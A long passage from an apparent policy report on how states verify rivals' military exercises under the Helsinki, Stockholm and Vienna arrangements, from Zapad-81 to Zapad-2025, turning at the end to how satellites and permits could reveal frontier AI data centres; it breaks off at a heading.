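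In 2014 the two countries settled for arrangements that were not legally binding. The Hudson Institute's *Reducing Russia-NATO Tensions* lists the American and Chinese navies among the participants in the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of rules for the western Pacific. That November the two defence ministries signed two memoranda. One provided for voluntary notices of major military activities, but its first annexes covered policy announcements and the observation of exercises, not missile launches. The other set rules for encounters between military ships, and the ministries added rules for aircraft in 2015. Neither memorandum settled the dispute over intelligence-gathering, and the encounter rules did not apply to coastguards or fishing boats.

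### What satellites could and could not add

By the late 1970s both superpowers had satellites that could locate warships by radar or by their radio emissions. These could confirm that two ships were in the same waters, but could hardly show which one had turned towards the other. A jet at 500 knots covers a nautical mile in about seven seconds, so a close pass would be brief. A photographic satellite in low orbit stays above a ship's horizon for roughly ten minutes at a time, and in 1972 American ones still returned their film to Earth in capsules, so a picture might arrive days or weeks later.

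Satellites probably did more for safety at sea by replacing some of the dangerous reconnaissance flights years before the agreement. But they could not replace ships everywhere. In 1980, American satellites followed Soviet armour into Afghanistan, while the Harlan County had to sail into the Barents Sea to watch an exercise.

National technical means, in the broader sense, include a ship's own radar and radio receivers, and these mattered more. The navy's 2022 message cites a simulated attack from beyond visual range, which a camera on deck would not record, though the crew could still detect the attacker's targeting radar. Most other breaches were best detected by a sailor with a camera, who was already present because the rules covered conduct towards his own ship. A rival has no such witness at a missile silo or a frontier AI training run.

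## How were exercise notices checked under the Helsinki and Stockholm documents?

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 came out of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which included 35 states from North America and Europe: the United States, Canada and almost every European country. Under the Act, participating states announced large exercises, but a foreign officer could watch a rival's exercise on land only if the host invited him. The Stockholm Document of 1986 gave the states a right to check the notices on the ground.

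### What Helsinki asked for

The Helsinki Final Act required states to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The notice had to give the exercise's name and general purpose, the states taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the approximate dates. A government that arranged a manoeuvre at short notice could announce it later, "at the earliest possible opportunity". The Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 km of its frontiers with other European participants in the CSCE, so most of its European territory was exempt.

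Announcing smaller manoeuvres or troop movements was optional. Governments invited observers "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and each host set the number of visitors and the conditions. The measures did not provide for inspections or mention national technical means (NTM). A government that suspected a hidden or misdescribed exercise had only the right to ask about it.

Darilek (1998), who co-wrote the RAND study of the European measures, writes that neither superpower really welcomed them. Europe's neutral and non-aligned states championed the measures. They had no part in the American-Soviet arms talks, but could at least learn from a notice about upcoming military activity near their borders.

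### The record to 1986

NATO members announced seven exercises in the first six months after Helsinki, including all those above 25,000 troops, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1976), the record of the British Parliament. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had announced none by October 1975, but that did not prove a breach. A British minister said in Hansard (1975) that, as far as London knew, no Pact manoeuvre since Helsinki had exceeded 25,000 troops, while NATO (1975) noted that their size was hard to estimate.

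Checking notices was difficult partly because troops were hard to count. Satellites photographed vehicles and camps, and analysts estimated troop numbers from the units they recognised. If they identified three divisions of 10,000 men each, the exercise would have 30,000 troops and the host would have to announce it. If each division had only 8,000 men, the total would be 24,000 and the host could stay silent. Both figures could be plausible, because some Soviet divisions had far more of their posts filled in peacetime than others.

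Moscow sent its first notice in January 1976, for an exercise in the Caucasus. By March 1978 NATO had announced seven manoeuvres above 25,000 troops, the Warsaw Pact six and the non-aligned states one, according to Hansard (1978). The two alliances differed more in the smaller manoeuvres they announced voluntarily. Of the 21 manoeuvres of all sizes that governments had announced by March 1977, thirteen were NATO's and only three the Warsaw Pact's.

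American officials were not always keen on the measures either. A 1977 State Department paper, published by the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted (2014), found that the Soviet Union had at first treated the measures "quite positively". It described a "vigorous approach" to notices that NATO was not matching, and suggested that Moscow was building up credit for the next CSCE meeting, in Belgrade. According to Unredacted, American officials also tried to avoid announcing Reforger, the regular exercise that brought US troops to West Germany, by calling it a "movement", which needed no notice under the Final Act.

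Eastern notices later became less detailed. In 1980 the Soviet Union announced a manoeuvre of about 30,000 troops in East Germany, and East Germany announced "Brotherhood in Arms 80", a manoeuvre of about 40,000. NATO (1980) complained that both notices were vague about the area and the units, and that the second did not give exact dates.

Neither host invited observers. A British defence minister said in Hansard (1984) that the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre in 1979, although NATO countries invited Eastern observers to most of theirs. His department had sent three observers to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres since Helsinki, two in 1978 and one in 1979, he said in Hansard's *Warsaw Pact manoeuvres observers*. In 1984 Eastern officers again attended NATO's autumn exercises, but the Pact did not return the invitation. In The Christian Science Monitor's *NATO and Warsaw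 Pact begin fall maneuvers*, a NATO official said the Pact had "always been reluctant to invite us".

With so few visits, Western governments had to judge most Eastern notices from a distance. East Germany was a partial exception, because agreements from 1946 and 1947 let small American, British and French military missions drive around much of the country, where they regularly watched Soviet troops. The missions had no such access to Soviet territory, where the most disputed exercise of the period took place.

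### Zapad-81

On 14 August 1981 Moscow announced manoeuvres in the Baltic Sea and in its Byelorussian and Baltic military districts. The exercise, Zapad-81, ran from 4 to 12 September, so Moscow had given the 21 days' notice that the Final Act required. But the notice left out the number of troops and the types of unit, which the Final Act also required, according to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981). Western diplomats asked the Soviet foreign and defence ministries for the missing details but did not receive them.

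The approximate size became public anyway. The British government noted in Hansard (1982) that Soviet press reports suggested about 100,000 troops had taken part. It also complained that Moscow had invited no observers, though the Final Act did not require Moscow to invite any.

London quoted Soviet newspapers for the number of troops instead of an intelligence estimate, perhaps to avoid revealing what Western sensors could detect. Satellites could photograph an armoured force that large, and Western ships could follow the Baltic part of the exercise from international waters. Any plausible count would have been far above the 25,000 threshold, so Moscow owed a notice whatever the exact figure. The exact figure mattered more to planners judging whether the force was large enough to invade Poland.

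The independent Polish trade union Solidarity opened its first national congress in Gdańsk on 5 September, the day after Zapad-81 began. The troops would have looked much the same from above whether their commanders wanted to train them, frighten the Poles or prepare an invasion. Secrecy probably wasn't the main reason for leaving the figure out of the notice, since the Soviet press was free to publish it. If Moscow wanted to frighten the Poles, the publicity helped.

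Western suspicions had some basis. According to the CIA (1983), the Soviet General Staff had scheduled another exercise, Soyuz-80, to start on 9 December 1980 as cover for sending 15 divisions into Poland. Earlier Soyuz exercises had used staffs and signals troops but no combat units. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, told allied officers that the exercise would probably be announced under the Helsinki Final Act, with less than the usual 21 days' notice.

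The troops never went in, and historians disagree about whether Moscow meant to invade or only to put pressure on the Polish leadership. If the notice had gone out, its date, area and number of troops could all have been accurate, and only the stated purpose would have been false. The short warning could also have seemed legitimate, because the rules allowed less notice for manoeuvres arranged in a hurry.

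In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Zapad-81 notice had violated a political commitment. The finding had little practical effect because the Final Act provided no penalty. At a meeting in Madrid that ended in September 1983, the CSCE states had already agreed to negotiate new measures with "adequate forms of verification". Those negotiations opened in Stockholm in January 1984.

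### What Stockholm changed

The talks lasted until September 1986. The text they produced appears in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the record of a Washington hearing at which Robert Barry, who led the American delegation, explained the agreement.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
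|---|---|---|
| Events to announce | Manoeuvres | Manoeuvres, and transfers or concentrations of troops |
| Threshold | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for a seaborne landing or parachute drop |
| Lead time | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of certain frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | If the host chose | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for a landing or drop |
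| Inspection | None | On demand, with no right of refusal |

The figures of 13,000 troops and 300 tanks applied only to forces organised as a division or as at least two brigades or regiments. Barry thought this condition made the agreement easier to verify. Analysts can count tanks in a photograph far more reliably than they can count soldiers, and a full Soviet tank division had slightly more than 300 tanks.

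A notice also had to give much more detail than before, including the numbers of troops, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters, the number and type of divisions, the planned air sorties, and the dates, area and tactical purpose of each phase. Inspectors and observers could compare many of these items with what they saw. But the Soviet Union refused to name the divisions taking part, although Western governments had done so since 1975. The names would have let analysts compare the exercise with what they already knew about each division's barracks and usual strength.

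The CSCE document required far longer warning for very large exercises. A state could not hold one with more than 75,000 troops unless it had told the others by 15 November two years before. An exercise held in September 1989 on the scale of Zapad-81 would therefore have needed an announcement by November 1987, so it would have been a poor way to respond to a sudden crisis in a neighbouring country.

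The Stockholm document left one gap in its requirement for advance notice. When commanders called out their troops without warning to test their readiness, the government had to notify the other states only when the activity began, and it had to invite observers only if the activity lasted more than 72 hours. Armies have a good reason to practise alerts, but during those first three days an alert could look a lot like preparation for an attack.

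### Satellites for two states out of 35

The Stockholm Document recognises that national technical means (NTM) "can play a role in monitoring compliance". That sentence does not require any state to share its satellite data, and unlike the ABM Treaty, the document does not forbid interference with NTM. A stronger clause would have been hard to justify in an agreement among 35 equal participants, because only the United States and the Soviet Union had reconnaissance satellites.

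The other 33 states had very unequal access to satellite pictures. Britain received a good deal of American intelligence, smaller NATO members got less, and neutral states such as Sweden, Switzerland and Austria had no alliance to supply them. If one superpower accused the other of hiding an exercise, a neutral government would have had to take the accuser's word or stay out of the dispute.

French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had proposed a remedy in May 1978, when he asked the United Nations General Assembly to consider an International Satellite Monitoring Agency that would help verify arms agreements and monitor crises for all members. A UN expert group reported in 1981 that the idea was feasible. The agency could begin by interpreting other countries' satellite pictures, then build its own receiving stations, and finally launch its own satellites. In the first stage it would have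 depended on the two governments that had the best pictures, and neither supported the plan. The agency was never created.

Commercial pictures were not yet good enough to replace it. The French satellite SPOT-1, launched in February 1986, sold images to foreign customers, but each dot in its sharpest pictures covered a square of ground 10 metres across, which is larger than a tank (about 7 metres long).

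On-site inspections were more equal, since any of the 35 states could demand one. Barry said that neutral and non-aligned delegations at Stockholm had also wanted a permanent consultative body. They lost interest once the Soviet Union accepted inspections without such a body.

The last big argument was over whose aircraft inspectors would use. The United States wanted inspectors to fly in their own aircraft or in ones from neutral countries, because a host's crew might avoid the places that mattered. The Eastern delegations insisted on the host's aircraft and got their way. On 17 September, during the last days of bargaining, the New York Times reported that Washington was ready to give in. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the leak had hurt the American position but probably hadn't changed the outcome.

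### The first inspections

The Stockholm document's rules took effect on 1 January 1987. A state could demand an inspection wherever it doubted that another was complying, and the host could not delay it by disputing the reasons. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites, and it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

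The United States was the first to use this right, choosing a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) gives the fullest account of the sources used here, though it mistakenly puts Minsk in Ukraine and dates the visit to the end of September, while other accounts date it to 28–30 August.

Moscow had announced 15,000 troops, enough to require a notice but 2,000 short of the number that required observers. US intelligence noticed elements of a tank division and a motorized rifle division, and suspected the total might be higher. A satellite probably could not distinguish a force of 15,000 from one of 17,000. Four American officers flew in from Frankfurt, with a Soviet navigator on board for the last part of the flight. They spent two days inspecting an area of about 20 square miles in Soviet jeeps and a helicopter.

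The four inspectors saw no headquarters, command posts or communications units, but they concluded that the exercise was no larger than Moscow had announced. They could hardly have counted 15,000 soldiers individually, so they must have relied partly on recognising units and equipment. Their finding was still better evidence than a photograph, because they could watch the units at work and compare what they saw with the notice. The Soviet Union later carried out a similar inspection in Turkey, and in August 1988 four West German officers inspected Soviet and East German troops in East Germany.

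Observers also began attending exercises regularly. In early February 1987 at least a dozen Western officers watched an exercise in western Czechoslovakia, the first observed under the new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1st War Games Observed Under East-West Pact* (1987). From April to October about 30 NATO officers attended nine Warsaw Pact exercises, and about 40 Pact officers attended eight of NATO's. A West German officer said that he and his colleagues had not learned much new about Warsaw Pact forces and had not expected to, but that they were pleased the visits had gone ahead without arguments.

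Hosts differed in how much they showed observers. Polish officers were the most cooperative. Soviet officers followed the rules strictly, pointing out command posts without letting anyone in. NATO let observers into command posts for map briefings but kept them away from communications equipment.

Inspectors and observers could do little about exercises just under the notification threshold. Eastern military writers complained that NATO had shrunk its manoeuvres to escape the new duties. West Germany planned four divisional exercises above 13,000 troops for 1987, down from seven in 1986, and kept others to between 10,000 and 12,000. The complaint came from a rival alliance, and West Germany may have had other reasons for the smaller exercises, which it was entitled to hold without notice.

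### Inspections or Gorbachev?

Soviet notices improved soon after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, so it is hard to separate the effect of inspections from that of his policies. In late August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, announced in Stockholm that the Soviet Union would accept inspections on its territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* quoted a Western diplomat as saying that a change of position on this issue could have "heavy implications" for other disarmament talks. According to the newspaper's *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the delegates finished the agreement in three weeks of hard bargaining after months without progress.

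The policy therefore changed before the first inspection, and there might have been no inspections without that change. In an interview after the conference, Barry suggested that the Soviet concessions might be part of Gorbachev's "campaign for openness". Better satellites are a less likely explanation, because the United States had been photographing Soviet exercises throughout the years when the notices were vague.

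The number of inspections was also small. As of February 1987, the Warsaw Pact had announced 31 more exercises for the year, 18 of them in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had to accept only three inspections that year, so if foreign governments had picked among those 18 exercises at random, each exercise would have had at most a one-in-six chance of being inspected. Under the earlier rule for hiding an event, inspections at that rate would deter a false notice only if the penalty were more than five times the gain, even if inspectors detected every false notice they checked.

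But governments used intelligence to choose which exercises to inspect. American intelligence had singled out the exercise near Minsk because of the units taking part, and the inspectors then answered a question the intelligence had left open. Targeted this way, a few inspections can deter more cheating than their number suggests, because the exercises that look suspicious from outside are the most likely to be inspected.

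Gorbachev's promises alone had not persuaded the Americans. Barry told the hearing in October 1986 that the Soviet Union had talked about openness in Stockholm but offered little military information, and he called faithful implementation "a big if". Senator Alfonse D'Amato, who chaired the hearing, doubted that a government that abused its own citizens would keep its word on security. A year later, American and West German officers at NATO headquarters said they were fully satisfied, basing this on what their colleagues had seen in the field.

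Gorbachev's policy better explains why Moscow accepted inspectors and sent fuller notices, while the visits better explain why NATO officers came to believe those notices. Soviet officers showed visitors what the Stockholm text required and little more, which suggests that the text also mattered. The two years after Stockholm cannot show how well inspections would have worked under a Soviet leader who wanted to hide something. The Vienna Document, which replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, later had to work with less cooperative governments in Moscow.

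## Could satellites make up for non-cooperation under the Vienna Document?

The Vienna Document gave European states more ways to question and inspect one another than any earlier agreement on military notifications. After 2008, Russia found ways to avoid most of the document's rules, and in 2022 it refused to use the procedure for suspicious troop movements. Other states then had to rely on their own observations.

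### Data, visits and questions

The CSCE states adopted the first edition, *Vienna Document 1990*, in November 1990. It kept Stockholm's thresholds for notices and observers and added an annual exchange of data. Every December each state lists its forces in Europe down to brigades and regiments, with each unit's peacetime location, authorised strength and major weapons. An analyst who recognises a regiment in a satellite photograph can look up where it is normally based and how many tanks it should have.

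States can check the lists through evaluation visits to the barracks. Each state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits, so a state with 300 units receives at most five. The limit on inspections of activity in the field stayed at three a year per host.

The document also created a procedure for "unusual and unscheduled" activity outside a force's normal peacetime locations. A worried state can demand an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply doesn't satisfy it, the worried state can call a meeting with the other state or with all the participating states, but the meeting can't order troops back to barracks.

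The 1992 edition, in the text hosted by FAS, lowered the thresholds.

| | 1990 | From 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice 42 days ahead | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Compulsory observers | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers at a seaborne landing or parachute drop | 5,000 troops | 3,500 troops |

It also encouraged a state whose activities worried others to invite them to visit. The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995, and its members kept the troop thresholds of 9,000 and 13,000 in later editions, including the current one, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011). A 2012 draft resolution proposed lower thresholds, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). Governments never agreed on them. At talks in 2016 and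 2018, Western delegations wanted stronger rules, while Russia preferred to keep the 2011 edition and its later amendments, according to the wiki article *Vienna Document*.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 partly made up for some states' lack of satellites. It let members make unarmed reconnaissance flights at short notice over one another's entire territory (Saradzhyan 2020, *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?*). The treaty took effect in 2002. The aircraft's cameras could show details down to about 30 centimetres, enough to distinguish a tank from a truck, and any member could buy copies of the pictures from any flight. Officers from the observed country flew on the aircraft, so its government could hardly call the pictures fakes, an advantage that American satellite photographs lacked.

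The flights had limits. The host country had 72 hours' warning, which was enough time to hide a few launchers but not an army. Russia also restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and in September 2019 it refused to let an American and Canadian team fly over part of a large exercise.

The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020, accusing Russia of violations. Russia left on 18 December 2021, after failing to get assurances that America's allies would not pass the pictures to Washington. By then Russian forces were gathering near Ukraine. The treaty still binds its remaining members, but they can no longer use it to fly over Russia.

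### Three hundred soldiers below the line

Zapad-2017, a joint exercise of Russia and Belarus, ran from 14 to 20 September 2017. The two governments announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the threshold for requiring observers. Before the exercise, Russia's ambassador to NATO, Aleksander Grushko, said Russia would allow observation only if the exercise met that threshold, DW reported.

About 10,200 of the troops were to exercise in Belarus, which notified the other OSCE states on 2 August, according to Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus*. The other 2,500 were to exercise in Russia, which sent no notice because its share was far below the 9,000-troop threshold.

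NATO disputed the total. An article that NATO (2017) published that December put it at 60,000 to 70,000, and compared other large Russian exercises with their official figures:

| Exercise | Russian military district | Announced | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2013 | Western | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | Eastern | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Central | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
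| Kavkaz 2016 | Southern | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Western | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

Russia's announced troop numbers differ most from NATO's estimates in the western and southern districts. They are much closer in the eastern and central districts, which NATO describes as outside the document's reach. An army that needs roughly 100,000 soldiers to rehearse a large war in the east is unlikely to need only 12,000 in the west. NATO was a party to the dispute and did not explain how it reached each estimate, but this pattern is hard to explain by miscounting alone.

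After Kavkaz 2016, Russia's own news agency, TASS, reported more than 120,000 military and civilian participants, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks, so other states did not need a satellite to learn the figure. As with Zapad-81, the Russian press published a number far larger than any its government had declared to other states.

### How splitting changes the count

The Vienna Document counts troops in "the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command", and the number must reach the threshold at some moment during the activity. A government can therefore stay below the threshold without hiding any troops, either by dividing them among exercises under separate commands or by staggering their participation so that too few take part at any one time.

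A host can stay below the Vienna Document's thresholds by dividing an exercise among several commands. Suppose 60,000 troops train in the same month. If they train under one commander, the host must give notice and invite observers. If the host splits them into five exercises of 12,000 under separate commanders, it must give five notices but need not invite observers. If it splits them into seven exercises of about 8,600, it need not do either. NATO says Russia made this easier by giving its Northern Fleet a separate military district in 2014. A host can also rotate units through the exercise. TASS reported that no more than 12,500 people had taken part in the southern area of Kavkaz 2016 at any one time.

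For Zapad-2017, NATO estimated that there were about 12,000 troops in Belarus, nearly 2,000 more than declared but still too few to require observers. Nearly all the disputed troops were in Russia, and the argument was over whether they were part of Zapad. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, described a "discrepancy" between Russia's briefing and the exercise. According to Nordwall (2017), in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*, Grushko replied that NATO was counting all military activity in Russia as part of Zapad.

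Satellites could photograph the other exercises but not the orders that connected them. The best public evidence came from General Oleg Salyukov, who commanded the Russian army. He told TASS afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise" and had used many ranges.

Outside estimates of the total also depended on assumptions. RUSI's *Zapad-2017*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute in London, added up the units likely to take part. Because the Belarusian defence minister said the exercise would stretch as far as the Kola Peninsula, the commentary included two Arctic brigades, or 9,800 men, and reached a total of 65,000 to 70,000. If each brigade sent only half its soldiers, that addition would be 4,900. Germany's defence minister had spoken of 100,000. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* called her figure greatly exaggerated and Russia's false. Moscow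 later cited the highest estimates as proof of Western hysteria, so its refusal to give a proper count also helped its propaganda.

### What the pictures and the visitors missed

Even within one exercise, photographs of vehicles give only a rough count of soldiers. Suppose a satellite finds 2,000 vehicles, mostly trucks, at a training range. At four soldiers per vehicle, there are 8,000 troops and the host has no obligations. At five there are 10,000 and it must send a notice, and at seven there are 14,000 and it must invite observers. An analyst starting from Russia's figure for Zapad-2017 would have had to detect an undercount of just over 2% to show that the exercise had crossed the threshold for inviting observers.

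Tanks are easier to count, but this didn't help much in 2017. Russia announced 250 tanks for the whole exercise, 50 below the threshold for inviting observers, and Belarus said about 140 of them would be on its territory.

Belarus did invite observers from seven countries, including Ukraine and Poland, RFE/RL (2017) reported. About 90 officials received invitations to view parts of the exercise, according to the Helsinki Commission's *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017). The commission, the American body that held the hearing on Stockholm, sent its adviser Alex Tiersky. His group had a briefing on 19 September and watched a live-fire display at the Borisov range the next day. He saw tanks, rocket launchers and aircraft in action, but had little chance to judge the size of the exercise.

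The visitors also heard that all the troops would be back at their bases by 30 September. Satellites were well suited to checking this promise, because it had a deadline and an empty camp is easy to recognise.

### Exercises without warning

Under the Vienna Document, as under Stockholm, exercises that begin without warning to the troops are exempt from advance notice. Russia began holding very large snap exercises of this kind in 2013. According to NATO, Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the General Staff, had reported 24 of them by November 2017. Some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. One of that size began on 26 February 2014, and the next day armed men without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. NATO says the exercise masked Russian troop movements.

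A satellite can show that an army has left its barracks, but the exemption depends on whether the troops knew beforehand. Fuel stores or field hospitals set up a week earlier might suggest that someone knew about the exercise in advance. An accuser would probably need intercepted messages or an informant to show that the troops themselves knew.

Inspectors were still working in Ukraine and Russia in 2014. By October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits to Ukraine, and 11 states had taken part in five visits to Russia, according to *Vienna Document*. But inspectors could not visit areas outside Kyiv's control. Armed men kept an international team out of Crimea in March, and separatists in Sloviansk held another team for eight days in the spring.

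### The build-up around Ukraine

In spring 2021 Russia moved tens of thousands of troops towards Ukraine and called it a readiness check. Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity, which led to a joint meeting on 14 April. EU members prepared recommendations that Russia never followed, according to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*. On 22 April the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered the troops back to their bases, but many vehicles stayed at a training ground near Voronezh, and satellite photographs could not show whether their crews were hours or days away.

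Zapad-2021 followed in September. Belarus announced 12,800 troops on its territory, again just below the threshold for inviting observers. Russia publicly gave a total of up to 200,000 across all the ranges, so it evidently did not mind if foreigners thought the exercise was huge.

In early November the American company Maxar released satellite images of armour massed near Yelnya, about 250 km north of the Ukrainian border. The images were more than thirty times sharper than the SPOT pictures on sale when the Stockholm talks ended. Reporters and governments without satellites could examine the same vehicles that American officials were describing. In early December those officials predicted that the force could grow to 175,000 troops.

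An inspection would have been the usual next step, but in January 2022 Russia turned down a Latvian request to inspect the Smolensk and Bryansk regions, citing the pandemic. The Vienna Document excuses a host when circumstances beyond its control prevent an inspection, so Moscow could again claim to be complying.

A joint exercise in Belarus raised more suspicion. Russia and Belarus said it was below the thresholds, while NATO expected up to 30,000 Russian troops. It was due to end on 20 February, but that day the Belarusian defence minister announced it would continue.

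On 11 February, Ukraine had already demanded an explanation of Russia's movements. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, asked for their purpose, exact locations and end dates, and for the units and equipment involved, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had also used the procedure, and their meeting took place on 14 February, according to the OSCE (2022).

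Russia replied to Ukraine by letter that day, saying that it was conducting no significant military activity that required notice and would not attend any meetings, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. Interfax's *Russia refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting* reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry also objected to how the request described Crimea. Ukraine refused to treat the letter as a reply because it was late and did not answer the questions, according to Suspilne, the Ukrainian public broadcaster.

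Konstantin Gavrilov, who led the Russian delegation at the Vienna arms control talks, told TASS that the movements were planned combat training. He denied only that they were unusual, and a photograph alone could hardly prove him wrong. Photographs combined with the annual data were stronger evidence because they showed units from Siberia and the Far East in camps thousands of kilometres from their bases, and Moscow had not credibly explained what exercise required that.

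The other states met without Russia on 16 and 18 February. On the 18th the American ambassador, Michael Carpenter, put the Russian force in and near Ukraine at 169,000 to 190,000, up from about 100,000 on 30 January, according to the American mission's text of his speech, *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022). His estimate included Russian internal security troops and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. His low and high figures differed by 21,000 troops, more than enough to require observers at an exercise. But even the low figure was thirteen times the observer threshold, so the uncertainty did not affect whether Russia owed an explanation.

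Observation could also test Russia's public statements. On 15 February its defence ministry announced that some units were going home and released film of tanks on railway wagons. NATO and American officials said they could see no withdrawal, and a senior American official said the next day that about 7,000 more troops had arrived. Commercial images showed a new pontoon bridge over the Pripyat river in Belarus, within a few kilometres of Ukraine.

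### One army, several readings

Western governments saw roughly the same Russian buildup but disagreed about its purpose. Washington and London warned that Russia would invade. French military intelligence doubted it because an invasion looked too damaging for Moscow, which had other options, as the chief of the French armed forces later admitted. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic.

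Field hospitals, bridges and stocks of ammunition made an invasion look more likely as February 2022 went on. But a government bluffing for concessions would also have had reason to supply them, because they made a threat more convincing. The American and British governments were confident that Russia would invade partly because of secret intelligence about its plans, which they described without showing the evidence. After the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, some allies were reluctant to take their word.

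The clearest public sign came only hours before the invasion. At about three in the morning on 24 February, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps near Belgorod, on the Russian side of the border. A commercial radar satellite, which can see at night and through cloud, had already shown a column of armour there. The jam was probably ordinary drivers held up by the column.

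Exposure did not deter Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In terms of the earlier rule for hiding an event, detection was almost certain, but Russia was not relying on secrecy and had accepted the likely penalties. The warning still had some value, because Western states sent Ukraine anti-tank weapons before the war and Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air defence units shortly before the first missiles landed.

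Commercial satellite images gave small states far more evidence than they had in 1986, but did not make them fully independent, because many of the best images came from American companies. In March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks, the United States suspended for several days Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government service.

### Zapad-2025

The next Zapad exercise took place from 12 to 16 September 2025. Belarus first planned for about 13,000 troops on its territory, then cut the number to about 7,000 and moved the main manoeuvres away from its western border. With 7,000 troops, Belarus did not have to send a notice or admit observers, but it invited foreign officers anyway.

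Officers from 23 countries visited the Borisov range on 15 September, including two from the United States and others from Hungary and Turkey. The Belarusian defence minister told the Americans they could look at whatever interested them. Belarus was trying to improve relations with Washington, so the invitation probably had more to do with diplomacy than with the Vienna Document. The visitors had no say over what happened on the ranges in Russia.

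Vladimir Putin visited one of those ranges the next day and said that 100,000 troops were taking part at 41 training grounds. That was more than three times the roughly 30,000 that Lithuanian intelligence had expected, whereas in 2017 foreign estimates had been several times Russia's figure. Putin may have counted supporting units and unrelated training, or he may have wanted a large number while his army was fighting in Ukraine. Outsiders had no inspection to check his figure against.

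Russia has not formally withdrawn from the Vienna Document, which has no end date, but inspectors have been unable to work in Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2023 Moscow stopped supplying the annual data. Satellites can still find Russian regiments, but the last official list of their bases predates heavy losses, a mobilisation and the creation of new divisions. When an analyst finds a Russian brigade in an unfamiliar camp, it is now harder to tell whether it has left its base or been given a new one.

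## What can a rival see of frontier AI development from outside?

No agreement obliges a state to tell its rivals about a frontier AI training run. Rivals have to rely on outside observation, much as foreign analysts have done with the Russian army since Moscow stopped supplying its annual data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data as national technical means (NTM) for observing AI development. These methods work best early in a project, when satellites can photograph the building site.

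### Buildings, cooling and power

A frontier model needs a data centre, a building or campus full of specialised chips. The biggest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these sites in a public database.

Epoch AI's researchers usually first hear of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images, according to Epoch's *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there, and then buildings that matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

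Epoch distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so dense cooling is a strong hint, but some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside.

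The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of size. Epoch counts the units, estimates the capacity of each from its type, fans and floor area, and then calculates

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware. The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. It estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit document.

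Permits often contain details that a photograph can't provide. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. In other countries such documents may not be online. China can therefore learn a good deal about American sites from county records, while the United States has fewer such documents on Chinese sites. During the Cold War, by contrast, geography gave the United States the better view of missile tests.

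### How accurate are the estimates?

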